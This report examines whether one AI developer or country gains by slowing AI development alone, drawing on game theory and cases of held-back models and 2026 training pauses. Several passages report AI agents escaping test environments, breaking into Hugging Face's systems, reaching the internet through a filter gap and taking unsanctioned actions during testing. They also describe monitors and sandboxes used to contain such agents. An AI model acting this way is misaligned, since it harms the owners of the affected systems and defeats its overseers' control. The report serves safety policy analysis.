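# Slowing AI development alone: what one developer or one country gains and loses

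## What does it mean to slow down alone, and why do people disagree about it?

Unilateral slowing means that one developer or one country slows or stops some part of artificial intelligence (AI) development without any agreement that rivals will do the same. The question arises mainly for the few developers able to build the most capable systems. They would slow down to let safety work keep up. That work includes alignment research, which aims to make a system behave as its developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and security for a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

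In December 2026, three American companies lead AI development: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and Google. All three have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese developers, who are some months behind the American companies.

Proposals to slow AI development go back at least to 2023, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw little value in those early proposals at the time. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models were then too weak for anyone to have learned much about alignment from extra time with them. Amodei's view changed partly because AI systems had begun to help build more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other reason was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a group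 of its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A good part of the industry now supported slowing down together, but whether anyone should do it alone is a separate, older dispute.

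### What a developer can slow

A developer can slow down at any of the several stages a model goes through before the public sees it. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Delaying pretraining delays every later stage, since a company cannot study, use or sell a model it has not trained. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers only pretraining, not all of the company's research and development.

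A developer's own staff can use a new model well before any customer does. This matters more than it used to. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. It also describes a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not yet announced, let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A company that wants to slow its use of AI to build better AI therefore has to restrict its own employees. In a modest example, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

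Holding a finished model back from the public therefore slows development less than it seems to. The company loses revenue and outsiders cannot misuse the model, but research inside the company continues, with the model as one of its tools. The developer may even extend its lead, the number of months by which it is ahead of the next developer, because releasing a model lets rivals learn from it. For example, they can use distillation, which means training their own models on the released model's answers.

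A developer can also release a model but hold back a single capability. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a self-driving car released with a cap on its speed, which makes it perform a little worse than it could. Similarly, a developer could sell a language model for most purposes but block it from writing attacks on software. The developer would lose the customers who wanted that ability but little else.

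A company that stops publishing its methods slows the developers behind it, who would otherwise get part of their progress without doing the research themselves, but it hardly slows its own work.

None of these steps have to affect models already in use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a 2026 dialogue, an opponent objects that China would race ahead during a one-sided pause. The supporter wonders whether the opponent is really worried about the economic cost of losing today's chatbots, and answers that a pause would slow only the training of new models and that inference (running existing models) could continue.

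Whether a company should slow down alone depends on which stage of development it would delay. A developer that delays pretraining by six months may lose up to six months of its lead, while one that delays a release by the same amount may lose a lot of money but none of its lead.

### Pauses, pacing and promises

A pause is a halt, usually for a fixed period or until some condition holds. The best-known proposal is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A developer that paces itself keeps improving its models, but more slowly than it could, so that safety work keeps up. Amodei stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".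 In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable while arguing that the industry must slow down.

In practice, pausing and pacing overlap. A company that delays one training run by a few weeks has paused something, even if it calls the policy pacing and keeps most of its researchers working.

Unconditional steps and conditional commitments differ more sharply. A developer takes an unconditional step whatever its rivals do. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it promised outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, and the 14-day wait is also unconditional. A conditional commitment is a promise to slow or stop if something happens first. The trigger may be a dangerous ability found in the company's own tests or the conduct of rivals. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause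 temporarily if other developers near the frontier did so too, and if systems existed to verify that they had. Anthropic concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The verification systems do not exist yet, so the pledge does not currently require the company to slow down.

OpenAI's best-known promise, from 2018, depended instead on a rival's success. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted by Askell and colleagues). AGI here means AI that matches the most competent people across all kinds of mental work. The promise did not oblige OpenAI to slow down while it was itself in the lead.

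### The two positions

People who oppose slowing alone usually don't deny the danger, but they argue that the most capable systems will arrive whoever builds them. If the most careful developer stops, a less careful one will soon take the lead and build the systems that matter most, and the developer that stopped will have little say in how they turn out. Anthropic takes this view of a full pause by one company, which it says "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought much the same, and that the companies wanted neutral guidance with government backing instead. The worry is greater when a country slows alone, because its rival may be an authoritarian state. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided American moratorium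 would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

People who favour slowing alone argue that a leader's choice changes what everybody else does. Followers build partly on the leader's results, so they slow somewhat when it does. They also look to the leader to judge what is necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too, and that holding back makes rivals substantially less likely to race. Restraint can also spread through the job market. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. On this view, someone has to go first, because if everyone waits for an agreement, nobody will start. Supporters also argue from self-interest that coming first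 does the winner no good if it loses control of what it has built.

Anthropic rejects a pause by one company but takes smaller steps on its own. These positions are consistent only if the size and kind of step matter.

### Two ways to draw the problem

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can be used to state the disagreement compactly. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either slow down or race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, use the following payoffs to set out the view of those who favour it. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

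| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from slowing together. The 4 stands for the hope that whoever gets to AGI alone can dominate everyone else.

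Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the numbers. They cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, arguing that haste makes a catastrophe more likely for both sides. They also cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first to build AGI would dominate when rivals might steal the model, copy it or sabotage the project. Racing alone is then no better than slowing together. If the payoff of racing alone drops by one more point, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if both keep to the plan, while either can catch a hare alone.

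| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too (3 against 2), but if B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Two outcomes are stable, one where both sides slow and one where both race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

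Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will slow. Then it is rational for A to slow if

*p* × (both slow) + (1 − *p*) × (A slows alone) > *p* × (A races alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race).

With the first table, this comes to 3*p* > 2*p* + 2, which would need a probability above 2, so no amount of trust in B is enough. With the second, it comes to 3*p* > *p* + 1, so A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The threshold of one half depends on the particular numbers. It falls if a mutual race looks worse and rises if slowing alone looks worse.

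Slowing alone earns 0, the worst result, in both tables, so even the stag hunt doesn't justify slowing regardless of what the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that sees A slow still does best to race, but in the stag hunt it does best to slow too if it believes A will stay slow. Slowing first can therefore work in the stag hunt if it is visible and credible.

Much of the disagreement over slowing down alone is about which payoff table describes the situation. Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from the same game between the United States and China. In the single-round version, the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan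 horse race*, disputes that this is clearly an arms race, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a developer that cares only about itself.

The answer depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how much more likely haste makes it, how much a winner could really take, and what the rival believes about these things. A developer that fears catastrophe may face one that thinks the risk negligible. The first then has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the second has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Formal race models, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues, cover mismatches of this kind.

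Both tables also leave out that there are more than two developers, that "slow" covers all the steps described above, and that developers choose more than once. Askell and colleagues think that leaving out repeated choices makes the tables too pessimistic. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward the others for restraint and punish them for not showing it, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt.

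### One company and one country

A company that slows alone can lose ground to a domestic competitor as easily as to a foreign one. It has no power over either, and antitrust law restricts the agreements it can make with them. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

A government can bind all the developers on its territory at once, which no company can do. If the United States required Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to slow down equally, none of them would lose its place to the others. Their remaining rivals would be foreign developers, out of reach of American law. The United States' choice to slow alone therefore depends mostly on China, whereas for a company China is one competitor among several. According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), Amodei wants democratic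 countries to slow together while tightening export controls on advanced chips, so that Chinese developers cannot use the slowdown to catch up.

An essay from the same year, *America First*, makes a simple case for one country slowing down alone. Many people who fear that China would overtake a slower America also believe that Chinese models have advanced by copying from public American ones. If they are right about the copying, slowing American models might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. But if Chinese developers can keep up their pace without American models to learn from, America would lose its lead.

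## What happened when developers held back a finished model or capability?

Since at least 2019, developers have held back some finished models for between a week and almost two years. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether one developer gains anything by waiting when no others have agreed to. They cover only a narrow kind of slowing, because development continued inside the companies.

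### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening text for several paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or learned weights. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam cheaply. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

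Other developers replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, none of which had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a release and then dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. But on 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its full model for almost eleven more weeks, although anyone could download a similar one.

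During the delay, outside researchers measured how credible people found the model's writing and how easily extremists could adapt it, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The Brown copy had been public for over ten weeks by then, so the likelier explanation is that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, rather than that the delay had prevented much harm.

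### LaMDA

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. The public could not talk to it freely until 21 March 2023, when Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to users in the United States and Britain. In the 22 months between, Google offered little more than a few constrained demonstrations to people who signed up. Its executives argued that the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. They also worried about Google's reputation, because people expect correct answers from a search company and such chatbots make things up.

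Two of the engineers behind the system, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, grew tired of waiting and left to found Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In December, Google's managers told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a small startup, but they announced Bard within ten weeks.

Google's caution seems to have achieved little. It spared users an unreliable chatbot for a time, but the flaw that had worried Google was still there when the wait ended. Google's own advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and its parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had no test that LaMDA needed to pass, at least none that it made public, so it had no obvious point at which to stop waiting until a competitor released a chatbot.

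### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic was one of two other developers holding back finished models when ChatGPT came out. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public because it did not want to speed up the field by showing what such a model could do. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, about a year after training it, and said it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

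By not releasing Claude in mid-2022, Anthropic may have delayed the rush into chatbots by a few months at most, though nobody can check this. The rush began that November without Anthropic. The company did produce research during those months, including a method it calls constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but waited seven months to release it, on the same day as Claude, because it wanted to make the model safer first. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers out of it, and OpenAI trained it further on what they found. In OpenAI's own tests, the released version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for prohibited content. Neither Google nor Anthropic could point to as clear a result. OpenAI had time for this work because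 no rival had a comparable model ready.

Yet OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, undid part of the delay themselves. ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, set off the race while GPT-4 was still in testing. Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in early February 2023, five weeks before the official release, and only later confirmed which model it was. OpenAI had also asked forecasters what might keep GPT-4 from speeding up competition as much. Their suggestions included waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

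### A week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

By 2025, delaying a release by even a few days had become expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone create a biological weapon. The model was days from release, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

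Bloomberg Businessweek gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They shut themselves in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was not dangerous enough to require stronger protection under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic released it slightly late, on 24 February. Amodei called even this short delay "painful" because of the competition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had launched Grok 3 a week before the release.

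The week's delay provided only information, since the model turned out not to need further safeguards. But the same concern arose about three months later, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model did better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons, and that this time the company applied the stricter safeguards.

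### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it would not release it to the public. In internal tests the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. It could also write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic said it withheld the model because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

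Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* launch page listed eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned over 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

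By 22 May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to an update Anthropic published that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical.

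Repairs were much slower. Software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in seven. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. A patch took two weeks on average, and users then had to install it. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days to allow time for patching and installation. Anthropic's general release came nine weeks after the announcement, before the 90 days could have passed for any flaw the programme found.

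In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not publish the details. Anthropic had already said in its own update that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have had to take much of the programme's success on trust.

OpenAI was close behind, though how close depends on the test. On 14 May, five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. The research group Epoch AI disagreed about exploits in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each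 model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The two models appeared within weeks of each other, so this suggests that ordinary progress would have taken four or five months to close the gap. The estimate is rough, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI also explained why others had seen no difference. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several benchmarks were too close to solved to distinguish between strong models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the newer version on two simulated company networks. Mythos Preview took over the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over the first in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI notes that no other model had taken over the second.

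The evidence of a lead is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI thought the money Glasswing brought in might explain much of the surge in discoveries. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their lead developer saw no sign that it went deeper than earlier tools. A source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that older models could also find flaws but needed more elaborate instructions. So the restriction probably denied attackers a real advantage in writing exploits and a smaller one in finding flaws.

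On 2 June, before ending the delay, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the programme to around 200 organisations, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). A week later, only 18 days after writing that nobody had adequate safeguards, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The delay never quite ended for the most dangerous uses, because Anthropic gave the stronger Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. It also restricted the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to its log of the model's history (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

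On 10 June someone published a method for getting around the new safeguards. Anthropic found that it turned up only minor, known flaws, but two days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it had to switch both models off worldwide until the government relented. That same month the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

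By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and others had a growing number of models with similar abilities, Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI then adopted a narrower restriction, announcing in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had now chosen to sell their models while withholding the dangerous capabilities.

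### The cryptographic findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They set no date for ending the secrecy.

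Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed to the Financial Times that the December weaknesses do concern algorithms in use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The centre called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

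A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics can't be patched like a software bug, so everyone who relies on the algorithm has to move to a different one. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Everyone else has time to switch too, as long as the findings stay secret.

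It is unclear how much of this the companies chose. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three agreed, but two sources told Reuters that they had, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). By this account, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

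Withholding the findings keeps the method from attackers while defenders prepare, but pausing the research also stops the companies from learning what else is weak. One of the Reuters sources put Anthropic's loss at nearly two months. The same source cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, and if it applies to the unreleased models that made the discoveries, a Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses early in 2027, before even OpenAI and Anthropic have finished switching. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Altman, by contrast, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when.

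The two companies' experience partly supports Soghoian. Each independently found weaknesses within months, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. So one company keeping quiet would have protected less than if both had.

The secrecy has so far allowed repairs to start early. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to adopt the new encryption immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans. But warning people about a flaw without describing it also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Every capable rival also learned from the warning that there was a flaw to find.

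### How the delays compare

| Held back | For how long | What competitors did meanwhile | What the delay achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Almost 9 months | Graduates published a copy after 6 months | Research on misuse, a detector |
| LaMDA (2021–23) | 22 months | Character.AI and OpenAI released chatbots | Little that lasted |
| First Claude (2022–23) | About a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Safety research, perhaps a later start to the chatbot race |
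| GPT-4 (2022–23) | 7 months | No rival released an equal | Fewer harmful answers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Under 2 weeks | xAI released Grok 3 | Reassurance about bioweapons |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 9 weeks, longer for the riskiest uses | OpenAI came close within 5 weeks | Thousands of flaws found, few yet patched, new safeguards |
| Cryptographic findings (2026) | No end date | Two companies found weaknesses separately | An early start on replacing encryption |

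Most of the delays lasted less than a year, and the longest achieved about the least. Delaying GPT-4 and Mythos Preview achieved more because their developers had specific work to finish and, for a while, a model that nobody else could match. Google also had a lead with LaMDA, but no specific work to finish during the delay. OpenAI had work to do while it held back GPT-2, but two graduates could match the model using borrowed computers.

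A delay can be useful even if rivals eventually catch up. A flaw that Mozilla repairs in May stays repaired when a rival releases its own model in June, but keeping an attack method secret protects people only until somebody else publishes it. The slow patching therefore matters a lot in judging Glasswing, and the value of the December secrecy depends on how fast banks, governments and software makers change their encryption.

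The sample is also skewed because it includes only delays that developers announced, described later or discussed with reporters. If a company quietly held back a model and its rivals never built anything like it, that case would be missing from the sample, even though it is the kind in which holding back alone would have worked best.

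## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed development in 2026?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced four slowdowns in which they stopped some training, a step beyond holding back finished models. The first three came after the companies' own models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The fourth did not follow an incident.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
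|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and a warning sign about a new model |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Under five weeks | An agent reached the internet on 20 September |
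| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then resumed this work in stages under tighter controls. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have the "Critical" level of hacking ability described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

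OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and only to the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two weeks, until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not say when the two weeks began.

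OpenAI used the time to look for weaknesses in its own research systems by attacking them, and to extend its monitoring. It began moving code written by its models into stronger sandboxes, closed environments that contain whatever runs in them, and began cutting riskier work off from the internet. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems to investigate. If those systems report a serious violation and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff should pause the activity.

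OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company needs this extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, so the new safeguards may slow it more over a year than the two-week pause did.

By 11 September, OpenAI was already selling Astra, and demand was so heavy that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that is short of chips gives up less by stopping a training run, because it can use those chips to serve customers. The shortage became visible only after the August pause, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, but it makes the losses from slowing harder to estimate.

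The September delay was a separate event. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the system that filters internet addresses. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It planned to restart them after confirming the repair and testing the system further. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access.

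The second pause was longer and broader than the two-week pause in August, and it casts doubt on how much OpenAI had achieved the first time. In August the company described new controls for keeping risky work off the internet. In its safety case for the September run, it assumed that the model could not reach the internet, but about a month later the model did. OpenAI had used the first pause to start installing controls, but evidently had not tested the internet filter thoroughly enough. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had spent the extra time attacking that filter.

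### Anthropic's first pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause around 1 September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. One happened during a cybersecurity test by the British AI Security Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during such testing, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

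The company responded much as OpenAI had. It built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a human, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Neither company had promised the other anything, but their summer pauses probably overlapped, since both were responses to similar accidents that came to light in July. It is therefore hard to learn from these pauses what happens when one developer slows and its closest rival continues at full speed, which is the case that worries opponents of slowing alone.

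Incidents like these also give a developer a business reason to pause. If it keeps training on a system with a known leak, it risks another attack on a stranger's computers, and the lawsuits and new regulation that might follow.

Some observers wanted more than repairs. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the employees' July petition, and asked companies to slow down next time before losing control of anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

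### Four chief figures agree, and David Sacks dares them

In the second week of September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other developers. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman expected agreement to be difficult because competitors might refuse. A few days later, most of those competitors said publicly that they wanted to slow down too.

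According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for the industry to pace itself. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", which surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

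Amodei's reasons included a forecast that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Yet his essay did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Anthropic took only the first of his three proposed steps by itself, which was to give outside evaluators access. The second and third steps, which would limit the speed of development, depended on other companies and governments.

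The others agreed with the direction but not to a timetable. Altman did give something up that weekend when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private may have removed some pressure to move fast, but it did not delay any particular model.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official with a large following in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a stunt for the November elections. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

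The dare was a reasonable test of whether the companies meant what they said. But Sacks had also promoted the argument that day that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, so a company could avoid looking insincere only by doing something he thought dangerous. In the essay, Amodei had tried to address that danger by accepting that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

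OpenAI paused again just over a week later, but only after its agent had reached the internet. Anthropic took eleven weeks to announce a delay, though no incident had forced it to.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives Amodei's purposes as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". If Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, the company will wait longer.

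Several news reports mistook this for a delay to a finished product. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week pause in a model's public release, but the delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train. Johnson also quotes Amodei's essay on two other delays. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, did not meet its own standard. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

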